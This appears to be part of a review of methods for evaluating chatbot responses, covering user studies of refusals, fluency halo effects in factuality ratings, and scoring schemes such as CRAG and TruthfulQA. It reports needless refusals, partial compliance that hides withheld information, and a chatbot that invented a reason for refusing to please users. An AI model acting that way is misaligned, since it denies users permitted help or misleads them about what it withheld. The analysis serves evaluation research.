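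Participants rated the baseline refusals as significantly more frustrating than the others, and as significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. Of the four measures, frustration best supports the case for asking users. An outside rater could at least try to judge the other three, but could not work out from any document or rule how frustrated somebody was.

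Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added one. They had 480 people in the United States rate eight responses each, for a total of 3,840. The questions sounded harmless, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. One question was how to make fire without matches. The participant was preparing for a camping trip in the benign version and wanted to be able to burn evidence of a crime in the malicious one.

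GPT-4o had written five responses to each question in advance:

- Direct refusal: declines without elaborating.
- Refusal with an explanation: declines and gives the reason.
- Redirection: declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance: gives vague or general information and never mentions that anything is missing.
- Full compliance: answers the question.

Each participant saw four full answers and one of each other type of response. For some participants, the chatbot answered the benign requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the rest it did the opposite. Participants used scales from 1 to 7 to answer ten questions about each response. The averages below come from the researchers' regression results for five of those questions.

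| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

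An explanation and a redirection each raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points over a direct refusal. Partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues count as a kind of refusal, was the best received, raising satisfaction by two points.

One likely reason is that partial compliance didn't feel like a refusal. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, they scored it only 1.3 points below a full answer, while they scored a direct refusal 4.2 points below. The researchers compare partial compliance to the tactics people use to avoid a flat "no". The questions also helped. One asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, which general information can largely answer, but such information would be less useful to someone who needed one specific fact.

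The transparency scores show a limit to what users can judge. Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal with a stated reason (4.41 against 4.25), even though GPT-4o was instructed to give no sign that it was holding something back. Users can't judge how open a chatbot was about withholding information if they don't know it did so. A rater who also had the full answer would notice what was missing.

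### Whether the motive mattered

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a user's motive has a negligible effect and that what matters is whether the response matches expectations. Their measure of that match was another rating by the same participant moments apart, so part of its strong link with satisfaction may be a halo effect. The negligible effect of motive is also an average over answers and refusals, and it hides a difference between them. Splitting the averages by motive gives approximately these figures, again calculated from the regression results:

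| Response | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Participants minded a direct refusal somewhat less when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Zheng and colleagues report the reverse, but they base this on individual terms in a regression model that can't be interpreted on their own. Refusing a malicious request was always correct in this study and refusing a benign one was always a mistake, so the model can't separate the effect of the user's motive from the effect of a mistaken refusal. Only the totals for each group, which the table gives,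 are reliable. They fit the votes on Chatbot Arena, where users accepted refusals more readily if the request was plainly harmful.

The last column shows how much users' ratings can differ from those of a rater following a safety guideline. When the motive was malicious, participants rated full help 5.8 for ethical appropriateness and a direct refusal 4.1. A rater following the guideline would have rated the refusal higher. The participants weren't necessarily confused, because instructions for making fire are harmless enough in themselves. But the person who wanted the answer is poorly placed to judge whether the chatbot should have given it.

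### True answers, false answers and refusals

A chatbot often abstains because it would otherwise have made something up, so to judge an abstention fairly, we should compare it with a false answer as well as a true one. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, with 599 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 18 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance, and clicked to reveal a response to each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to every question, and the researchers had checked them.

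Participants were in one of five groups. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. The remaining responses were split equally between true and false answers. In two of the groups that saw refusals, the chatbot said only that it was unable to answer the question. In the other two, it added that it hadn't found enough relevant information, or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

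| Refusals seen | True answers | Hallucinations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, reason given | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, reason given | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw all three, participants were more satisfied with true answers than with hallucinations, and more satisfied with hallucinations than with honest refusals. Yet they could tell hallucinations from true answers to some extent, rating the accuracy of hallucinations at about 3.1 on average and that of true answers at 3.9.

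An average of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that participants were often unsure or thought the answer partly right. The result therefore doesn't show that people like being told things they know are false. A stricter test would compare refusals only with the hallucinations that a participant had rated 1 or 2 for accuracy. The wording of the question may also have lowered the ratings for refusals. The question was "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", and a refusal doesn't contain an answer. Zheng and colleagues asked how satisfied participants were with the way the chatbot had handled the request, which suits refusals better.

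When participants were asked about refusals in general at the end, they gave an average rating of 3.0 to the statement that they would rather get some answer than none. That response was lukewarm, even though they had just rated false answers more than a point above refusals. An evaluator who asked only for their general opinions would have missed how strongly they reacted to real refusals.

### The same sentence, heard too often

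Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals among the 18 responses. When there were four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. The drop from 1.91 to 1.41 was significant, even though the refusals had the same wording.

This is perhaps the best evidence for asking users. A rater who scores refusals one at a time would give the sentence the same score in both groups, because only the reader's experience differed, not the text. Participants who received four refusals also saw each reason twice, and the repetition may have made the reasons look like stock phrases. The experiment can't separate that effect from growing impatience with refusals in general, but an evaluator could test it by varying the wording.

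Refusals had less effect on how participants saw the chatbot as a whole. After the last question, they rated it on 13 items covering qualities such as friendliness, competence and trustworthiness. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the five groups. The chatbot that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the others on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. This is consistent with a small penalty for refusing, but one much smaller than the gap between answers and refusals in the ratings of single responses.

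The average also hides differences between users. Nahar and colleagues measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, roughly how much someone wants a definite answer and dislikes uncertainty. Participants who scored high on this, one standard deviation above the mean, rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. The difference was not significant at average or low levels. The same high scorers were also less able to tell true answers from hallucinations. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among those who scored low.

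Seeing the chatbot refuse didn't increase participants' trust in it. The groups that saw refusals didn't rate its answers as any more accurate, though a chatbot that admits ignorance might be expected to be more believable when it does answer.

### A refusal in the middle of a longer conversation

The participants in these experiments had no personal need for the answers. Zheng and colleagues gave their participants roles to play, and Nahar and colleagues gave theirs questions from a standard test set. If the case for asking users rests on what only users know, people with nothing at stake can only partly stand in for them.

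In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. In the survey, both groups rated the psychological impact of refusals described in news reports and on Reddit, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals averaged 4.07 and users 3.64, with standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.92. The users' lower average is consistent with the case for asking them, but the gap is small relative to the spread of the ratings, and both groups were small. Only 13 of the users said they had received such a refusal themselves.

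The interviews are more informative. Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five phases, from the user's expectations to what happens afterwards. A rater who sees only the refusal misses the first and last of these.

One man told a chatbot that alcohol affected him more as he got older. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. A rater with a checklist like the one Mu and colleagues wrote for "soft" refusals would give credit for the referral. But the man felt "infantilized", because he already knew he could see a doctor. He also began to wonder who else might see what he had written, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. A rater could not learn about either reaction from the wording of the refusal.

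Another participant's account casts some doubt on the high scores for partial compliance. She said that soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, can feel gentler to newcomers. She learned to spot them with experience and came to prefer hard refusals, because at least she knew she was being refused. Zheng and colleagues showed each participant only one example of partial compliance, so their study couldn't detect a reaction that builds over months.

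Views of a refusal can also soften with time. Across both groups in the survey, refusals received an average rating of 3.49 for short-term impact and 4.07 for long-term impact. One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later said it "did the right thing". If an evaluator had asked him right after the refusal, he would have given it a low score that accurately reflected how he felt then.

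Six interviews are too few to show how common any of these reactions is, and the scenarios in the survey came mostly from people who had complained online, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator can still use the interviews to find where a rating sheet goes wrong. For example, a rater would probably mark a suggestion to go for a walk as a usable next step, but a disabled participant found such advice upsetting.

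### When satisfaction rewards a false answer

An obvious objection to relying on users' ratings is that users will often be happier with a false answer than with an honest refusal. A chatbot that scores well with them may just be one that never declines to answer. Nahar and colleagues raise this objection themselves and warn that developers who train chatbots on such preferences may teach them to guess.

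Suppose a chatbot answers 18 questions and gets half of them wrong. Its developer is considering three versions that each decline two questions. The last column assumes that users are as satisfied with each type of response as the participants were on average. The averages for answers come from the group that saw no refusals, and the averages for refusals come from the groups that saw two.

| Chatbot | True answers | False answers | Refusals | Average satisfaction |
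|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3.38 |
| Declines two questions it would have got wrong, with a reason | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3.26 |
| Declines two questions it would have got wrong, without a reason | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3.18 |
| Declines two questions it would have got right, with a reason | 7 | 9 | 2 | 3.17 |

The chatbot that answers everything gets the highest satisfaction score. The bottom two score almost the same, although one withheld two false answers and the other withheld two true ones. A developer who saw only these scores would remove refusals altogether, and couldn't tell a well-judged refusal from a needless one.

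The objection rules out satisfaction as the only score, but few people who want to ask users would propose that. Nahar and colleagues recommend measuring whether the answers are correct, whether the refusals are appropriate, and how users perceive both, and keeping these results separate. In the table, the counts of true and false answers show which chatbot stops answering when it should. The satisfaction scores show that giving a reason makes the same two refusals easier to accept, which the counts can't show.

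User satisfaction, like side-by-side votes, is safest for comparing refusals of the same question, once a rater has established that the chatbot should decline. Even then, a rater has to check the stated reason. Nahar and colleagues assigned the two reasons to refusals in their experiment regardless of what the models had found, and participants responded equally well to both. A chatbot could therefore please users with a reason it had made up.

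Some of the conflict between satisfaction and correctness comes from asking users to rate answers before they can find out whether the answers are right. A user who is wrongly told on Saturday that the library opens at noon on Sunday will be satisfied until they arrive and find it closed. If the evaluator asks again on Monday, the user will probably prefer the chatbot that admitted it didn't know. Follow-up questions cost more and many users won't reply, but even a small sample would show how much the ratings change.

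An evaluator who can't ask users every time can find out where raters are a good substitute. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes a suitable design. After each dialogue, the user answered a set of questions about it, and an outsider then answered the same questions with instructions to respond as if they were the user. With refusals, the two sets of scores might match well for clarity but badly for frustration. The evaluator could then let raters score clarity and ask users only about the items that raters get wrong.

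## Can raters judge factuality apart from fluency?

Evaluators assume that raters can judge an answer's accuracy separately from its writing, whether the raters score answers, compare them, tick boxes or report their reactions as users. The chatbot that invented a noon opening for the library wrote a smooth, friendly sentence, and a rater who enjoyed reading it may have been more likely to believe it. That would be a halo effect, in which a good impression of the prose raises the factuality score. A bad impression can lower scores in the same way.

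Fluency is likely to create a halo effect in factuality ratings because people tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) review psychological research in which people were more inclined to believe statements that were easy to take in, for example because they had heard them before. Raters can fill in a Likert scale without checking anything, but 9 of the 19 papers that Elangovan, Liu and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used such scales to judge whether a language model's answers were correct and complete.

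### Why correlated scores aren't enough

A halo effect would make scores for different qualities rise and fall together. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people rated 200 pieces of AI-written feedback for students, and their scores for several qualities were positively correlated. Clarity correlated only weakly with the other items (0.10), mainly because nearly all the feedback was clear.

Scores for fluency and factuality may also correlate because good chatbots both write well and get their facts right. Carroll's 1966 scores for the intelligibility and fidelity of translations were almost perfectly correlated. A halo effect may have contributed, but garbled translations also lose meaning. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay scoring, therefore counts as halo only the correlation that remains after a statistical model accounts for the quality of the essays.

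An experiment can show more clearly whether raters separate factuality from fluency. Raters could score two answers that make the same three claims, one in clumsy prose and the other in polished prose. If they give the polished answer a 4 for factuality and the clumsy one a 3, the facts can't explain the extra point.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two tests close to this. In both, crowd workers marked whether chatbots' responses contained various kinds of error, including factual errors, self-contradictions and irrelevant content.

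For the first test, the researchers mixed in some responses that the same chatbot had written for a different request. A how-to guide in place of a news summary is irrelevant, but its facts are just as accurate. Workers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses, even though their instructions told them to judge each kind of error separately and explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality.

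For the second test, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbots sound either authoritative or unsure. They carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
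| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did when the chatbot sounded unsure, but less than a tenth as many when it sounded confident. The researchers found the most errors in the confident responses, where crowd workers found the fewest.

The researchers' percentages are based on small numbers, however. They are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The crowd's shortfall is larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones by roughly two standard errors or a little more, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. The difference between assertive and ordinary responses could easily be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased.

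Tone can't explain why the workers missed so many errors in the ordinary responses. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of responses, which they had to examine for every kind of error. Median pay in the study was over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair.

The way the researchers combined labels may have hidden more errors. About four workers judged each response, and the researchers used the majority label, averaging ties. If each worker had a 30 percent chance of spotting a given error, the combined labels would include only about 22 percent of such errors.

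### Mixed evidence since 2023

The chatbots in that study are now old, but newer ones can produce the same kind of persuasive error. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They often confused correctness with relevance or with support from sources, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. When asked about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible pages on topics such a summit might have covered. The study gives examples of the problem but can't measure its extent, because it had only three evaluators and no comparison group.

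By contrast, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) conclude in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* that a strong halo among the human raters is unlikely. They compared rater agreement on texts with similar scores for every quality and texts with uneven scores, such as a fluent summary with factual errors. If a halo affected some raters more than others, they should have disagreed more about the uneven texts, but agreement was similar in both groups. However, this test can't detect a halo that all the raters share, because raters who all trust a fluent summary and overlook its error still agree with each other.

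*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) changed the facts in a text and measured how scores for other qualities changed. In the study, 148 IBM employees each read four ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43 percent of the claims in a biography were wrong. One group read the original text, one read it with the wrong claims highlighted, and one read it with the correct claims highlighted. For the other two groups, the researchers either replaced wrong claims with "[..]" or made them vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants rated each biography from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

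| Version | Correctness | Coherence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.45 |
| Wrong claims highlighted | 2.78 | 3.77 | 3.39 |
| Correct claims highlighted | 3.17 | 4.20 | 3.61 |
| Wrong claims removed | 3.77 | 3.70 | 3.07 |
| Wrong claims made vague | 3.78 | 4.00 | 3.43 |

Correctness was significantly higher in the last two versions than in the other three, while coherence and completeness didn't differ significantly. The participants apparently noticed some of the errors without marking the text down much for coherence. The vague version scored just as well as the one with gaps marked "[..]", which suggests that the higher correctness scores didn't depend on the marks implying that somebody had checked the rest. The result fits the finding by Nahar and colleagues that users can partly tell hallucinations from true answers.

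However, correcting a text in which 43 percent of the claims were wrong raised its correctness score by only about 0.6 points, a small effect for such a drastic change. Participants didn't necessarily believe the errors, since even those who saw them highlighted gave the text an average score of 2.78. The scale didn't specify what score a text with that many errors should get.

Participants could check each biography against a Wikipedia article, but those who read the original version opened the link in only 58 percent of tasks. Almost nobody had heard of the people described, so in the other 42 percent of tasks participants had little basis for judging accuracy except how the text read.

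People respond to errors, but they miss many, and tone affects how many they miss. Neither experiment proves that raters can or can't separate factuality from fluency in general.

### Keeping the prose away from the judgement of fact

A common precaution is to have raters score fluency before they see the source. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) points out that they don't need the source to judge fluency. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), raters scored each sentence's fluency without seeing the reference text, then scored how much of the reference's meaning it contained.

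Having raters score fluency before they see the reference protects the fluency score, because they can't mark down a smooth sentence for misreporting a text they haven't read. It doesn't protect the factuality score, and may even make it less accurate, since the rater has just recorded a good impression of the answer. The study used only this order, so it can't show what difference the order made.

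It is safer to have different people score factuality and fluency. Hosking and colleagues had one group look for errors and give overall scores, and another give only overall scores. The first group's overall scores matched the errors more closely, so answering one item affected the next. When Sunkavalli had language models grade essays, asking for each score in a separate request halved the halo effect, although people may not behave the same way.

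A separate rater for factuality still reads the answer's persuasive prose. Elangovan and colleagues recommend giving that rater a list of claims instead of the answer, which removes most of that prose. For example, "The library opens at noon on Sunday" sounds less convincing alone than when it is followed by a description of an afternoon spent browsing.

There is some evidence that people can judge single claims consistently. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two annotators with web access labelled 109 claims from English biographies as correct or incorrect. They agreed on 88.1 percent of the claims, with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was lower when crowd workers scored the factuality of whole answers for Kamoda and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.31. However, the annotators for *Truth in Contrast* were also its authors, so the higher agreement may be due as much to their care as to the shorter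 texts.

### Making raters use the evidence

Giving raters a source helps only if they read it. An evaluator can make this more likely by requiring them to highlight the line that supports each claim. For the Saturday opening time, the rater would highlight the line in the library's notice that lists 10 a.m. No line supports the Sunday opening, so the rater discovers the error when looking for one. The evaluator can also check the highlighted lines quickly to find raters who guessed. Raters must be able to highlight several lines for one claim, because a claim such as "it opens an hour earlier on weekdays" depends on two.

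The studies here don't compare raters who had to mark evidence with raters who didn't. But *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) shows a problem that can arise when raters give only one verdict on a whole text. The researchers studied four collections of summaries, in which each summary was labelled faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers suspected that people instead accept a summary if most of it is right.

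To test this, they had five language models judge every sentence and combined the results in two ways. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under averaging. The existing labels correlated better with the average than with the strict score for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five models in the other two.

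The researchers also looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up between 2 and 40 percent of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. One annotator compared 78 of the flagged sentences with their sources and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Because the models chose the sentences and only one person checked them, this result can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that labels other researchers treat as correct can miss real errors. A false sentence seems to be harder to notice when the sentences around it are true.

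Careful checking is expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a protocol for finding factual errors that produced high agreement but took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30 for each 300-word text. If crowd workers rate thousands of answers, it makes sense to check a random sample of the same answers this carefully, to learn how many errors the workers miss and whether they miss more in one chatbot's answers than in another's.

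### Experts and the option to leave a claim unjudged

An evaluator who hires experts to judge factuality has to check that they are experts. Raters for *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) decided whether "they" meant one person or several. Among native English speakers from a crowdsourcing site, those who said they were experts in the language were right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for those who didn't. Local students who weren't native speakers but had studied English were right 80.8 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that many crowd workers misunderstood what counted as expertise. The task involved grammar and meaning rather than facts about the world, but the results suggest that evaluators should test raters on questions with known answers instead of asking about their qualifications.

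Low agreement among crowd workers may reflect too little time rather than too little knowledge. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers judged how well 900 chatbot responses supported the user's ability to make their own decisions. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32. The researchers suggest that the workers may have known too little or spent too little time. If the problem is time, hiring experts at the same rate per answer won't solve it. The same uncertainty applies to Hosking and colleagues' comparison of crowd workers' judgments with their own, because the researchers were more careful but not necessarily experts on the topics.

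Experts seem to treat answers as either true or false rather than true to some degree. In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) studied a chatbot at AFAS, a Dutch software company. Support staff rated its answers from 1 ("very untrue") to 5 ("very true") during their normal work, and 177 of the 233 ratings were a 1 or a 5. Staff chose which answers to rate, so they may have skipped the doubtful ones. Still, if experts mainly use the ends of the scale, a five-point rating gives little more information than a yes-or-no question.

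Experts can also overlook some kinds of error. The subject experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) devised careful questions to test a system that answers questions about research papers, but most didn't check whether its citations were accurate. Experts need a checklist as much as crowd workers do.

Raters who lack the knowledge or evidence to judge a response should be able to answer "I cannot judge". On a form that asks only whether a response contains a factual error, "no" can mean either that the rater checked every fact or that nothing looked wrong. Raters who don't check the facts are more likely to miss fluent errors, because these look right. On a scale from 1 to 5, an unsure rater may choose 3. Elangovan and colleagues cite research showing that when people rate the same thing twice, they are less consistent about middling ratings than extreme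 ones.

The evaluator has to decide how to count the claims that raters left unjudged. Suppose a rater judges 80 of 100 claims and finds 72 of them true. Accuracy is 90 percent among the judged claims, but it could be anywhere from 72 to 92 percent among all 100. The unjudged claims are probably the obscure ones, on which chatbots are more likely to be wrong, so dropping them may make the chatbot look more accurate than it is. It is best to report the number of unjudged claims and send them to an expert.

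### Rating against a document that may be wrong

Many evaluators avoid part of this difficulty by asking only about faithfulness, so raters can check the library's opening time against the notice without knowing whether the notice is correct. People still missed errors in the summaries that Zhang and colleagues studied, because raters don't necessarily check a claim just because they can. But the evaluator can use the document alone to find out who was right.

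But the evaluator loses any protection against false documents. Suppose a user asks when the library opens on Saturday. The notice says 10 a.m., but the library has since changed this to 11 a.m.

| The chatbot's answer | Does the notice support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "It opens at 10 a.m." | Yes | No |
| "It opens at 11 a.m." | No | Yes |
| "The notice says 10 a.m." | Yes | Yes |

Raters who see only the notice should give the first answer full marks for faithfulness and call the second a hallucination. They would be following their instructions, even though a user who trusts the first answer would wait outside for an hour. The third answer is true because it only reports what is written in the notice, but a user who relies on it will wait just as long unless the chatbot adds that the notice may be out of date.

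Raters who know the true facts might mark down an answer that faithfully reports false data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) suggests that people can avoid this. Language models wrote texts from factual, fictional and deliberately false data, and both people and another language model scored how faithful the texts were to the data. The model's scores averaged 0.35 points higher than people's for texts based on true data, but only 0.16 points higher for texts based on false data. Across a larger set of texts, the model's own scores differed by only about 0.05 points between true and false data. People therefore don't seem to have marked texts down because the data was false.

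The developer couldn't tell what to fix from the first answer's low factuality score alone. The faithfulness score shows that the chatbot read the notice correctly, so somebody needs to correct the notice. The second answer is less reassuring than it looks, because the chatbot may have guessed 11 a.m. or remembered it from an old web page, and might be wrong about the next question.

Checking the documents separately can also take much less work than checking every answer for truth. If 200 of the test questions are about the library's notice, one phone call to the library is enough to check the opening times they all rely on.

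## Can answers and refusals share one score?

An evaluator who wants a single ranking has to score refusals on the same scale as answers. If a chatbot says it can't tell when the library opens, the evaluator can phone the library to find out, but the call won't settle how many points the chatbot deserves for its admission. It helps to sort the responses into four cases first, because most rating items make sense in only some of them.

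| | The chatbot answers | The chatbot declines |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | Factuality, faithfulness, completeness and fluency all apply | A needless refusal. Clarity and politeness apply, but no stated reason can be a good one |
| Unanswerable question | An unsupported answer. Faithfulness is low, factuality depends on luck, and completeness has no meaning | A warranted refusal. Clarity, politeness, the reason and the next step apply |

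For safety refusals, the rows become requests that the chatbot should and shouldn't help with.

A bare refusal makes no claims, so the share of its claims that are true is zero divided by zero, and its factuality is undefined. On some rating forms, raters must enter a number anyway. A 1 rates the refusal the same as a false answer, a 5 the same as a perfectly accurate one, and a 3 the same as one that is half true. Any of these scores records a judgment about how much a refusal is worth as if it were a measurement of the text's factuality.

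Katsis and colleagues ran into this problem when they used an automatic measure of faithfulness to score responses to 55 unanswerable questions. The reference responses, most of which declined to answer, scored 0.18 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.19 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.21, although both answered about 80 percent of the questions with no passage to support their answers. The measure is based on how well the passages support a response, and a refusal matches nothing in them.

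### How the mix of questions can reverse a ranking

Suppose raters score two chatbots from 1 to 5. System A answers every question, averaging 4.5 on answerable questions and 1 on unanswerable ones, where it makes things up. System B answers three quarters of the answerable questions, averaging 4.5 on those, and gets a 1 each time it needlessly refuses one of the rest. It refuses every unanswerable question well and gets a 5 each time.

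| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 4.5 | 3.63 |
| Unanswerable questions | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| All questions, if 80 in 100 are answerable | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| All questions, if 95 in 100 are answerable | 4.33 | 3.69 |

B ranks above A on the first test and below it on the second, although neither system changed. The order reverses when the share of answerable questions crosses about 82 percent.

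Real test sets fall well on either side of that line. In *CLAPNQ*, 48 percent of the questions are labelled unanswerable, so B would win 4.29 to 2.81. In *MTRAG*, which comes from the same company, the figure is about 7 percent, excluding remarks such as "thank you", so A would win 4.27 to 3.72. Annotators for *MTRAG* had instructions to make about a quarter of their questions unanswerable but also to keep most conversations completely answerable, so nobody seems to have chosen 7 percent as a realistic share.

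The pooled mean also depends on who scores the refusals. Users in the study by Nahar and colleagues rated their satisfaction with refusals below 2 out of 5. If B's refusals scored 1.9 instead of 5, B would lose the first test too.

Separate scores show that A is better on answerable questions and B on unanswerable ones. But B's score of 3.63 on answerable questions still combines good answers with needless refusals. It is more useful to report that B answers 75 percent of these questions and that its answers average 4.5. A developer can then see that B's answers are as good as A's and that B refuses too often.

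### Scoring a response without an answerability label

Some published rules score the response alone, which in principle avoids the mix of questions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) has 817 questions, picked because language models get them wrong, as Rosenthal and colleagues note. Raters judge whether a response is true and, separately, whether it is informative. A response is true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

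If refusals count as truthful, a chatbot that refused everything would be 100 percent truthful. A second label, for informativeness, guards against rewarding it. But when an evaluator reports the share of responses that are both true and informative, a refusal scores zero, the same as a falsehood.

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scores refusals between correct and incorrect answers. Its 4,409 factual questions cover finance, sports, music, films and general topics, and are for chatbots that can look things up. A perfect answer scores 1, and an acceptable answer with minor errors scores 0.5. A missing answer scores 0, and an incorrect one scores −1. The average is the chatbot's "truthfulness".

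We can work out how sure a chatbot should be before it answers under these scores. If its answer has a probability p of being perfect and is otherwise incorrect, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Refusing earns 0, so answering is better when p, the chance that the answer is not wrong, is above 0.5. If the chatbot can give an acceptable answer at best, the average score for answering is 1.5p − 1, and it should answer only when p is above two thirds. In general, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the threshold is c / (1 + c). An ordinary accuracy score has no penalty for wrong answers, so c is 0 and any chance of being right makes guessing better than refusing. An evaluator who thinks one wrong answer about medicines outweighs nine right ones should set c at 9, and the chatbot should then answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure.

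The choice of −1 is thus a judgement that one wrong answer cancels one perfect answer, and it affected some of the results. With automatic grading, GPT-4 Turbo without external sources got 33.5 percent of questions right and 13.5 percent wrong, and declined the rest. With web pages and a database, it got 43.6 percent right and 30.1 percent wrong, so its truthfulness score fell from 20.0 to 13.4 percent. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been less than about 0.61 points, its score would have risen.

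Five of the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested without search results scored below zero, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored. FLAN-T5, an older model, scored 0.7 percent by declining 82 percent of the questions and getting 9 percent right. Mixtral got 21 percent right but scored −6.2 percent because it was wrong more often.

People graded the responses of five commercial systems, and two of these came out almost level in spite of very different habits:

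| | Perfect | Acceptable | Incorrect | Missing | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.9% | 41.5% |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 41.4% |

ChatGPT Plus hardly ever declined to answer and was wrong a quarter of the time, while Meta SG declined more than a fifth of the questions and made fewer mistakes. ChatGPT Plus would lead by 54 to 49 if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.5, but Meta SG would lead by 25 to 16 if it were 2. The scores also depend on the mix of questions. When the researchers weighted each type of question by how often real users ask it, Meta SG rose to 50.5 percent, while ChatGPT Plus stayed at 41.8 percent.

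Graders had to give a missing answer 0, whether it was an honest "I don't know", a request to clarify the question, or an empty response after a system error. A needless refusal gets the same 0 as a warranted one. Developers can't use this score to improve the refusals themselves, since the only way to gain points is to replace them with correct answers.

Graders entered 0 for missing, 1 for incorrect, 2 for acceptable and 3 for accurate, and the researchers later converted these numbers into different final scores. Anyone who mistakenly averaged the original numbers would rank refusals below false answers.

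### Scoring against an answerability label

To reward a warranted refusal more than a needless one, an evaluator has to know which questions are answerable. Katsis and colleagues used such labels to repair the automatic scores that had treated refusals so badly. A language model first judges whether each response declines, and the response then gets a score between 0 and 1:

| | Declines completely | Answers in full or in part |
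|---|---|---|
| Answerable, at least in part | 0 | The usual quality score |
| Unanswerable | 1 | 0 |

With this rule, the score for the reference responses to the 55 unanswerable questions rose from 0.18 to 0.87, while the scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B stayed at about 0.20.

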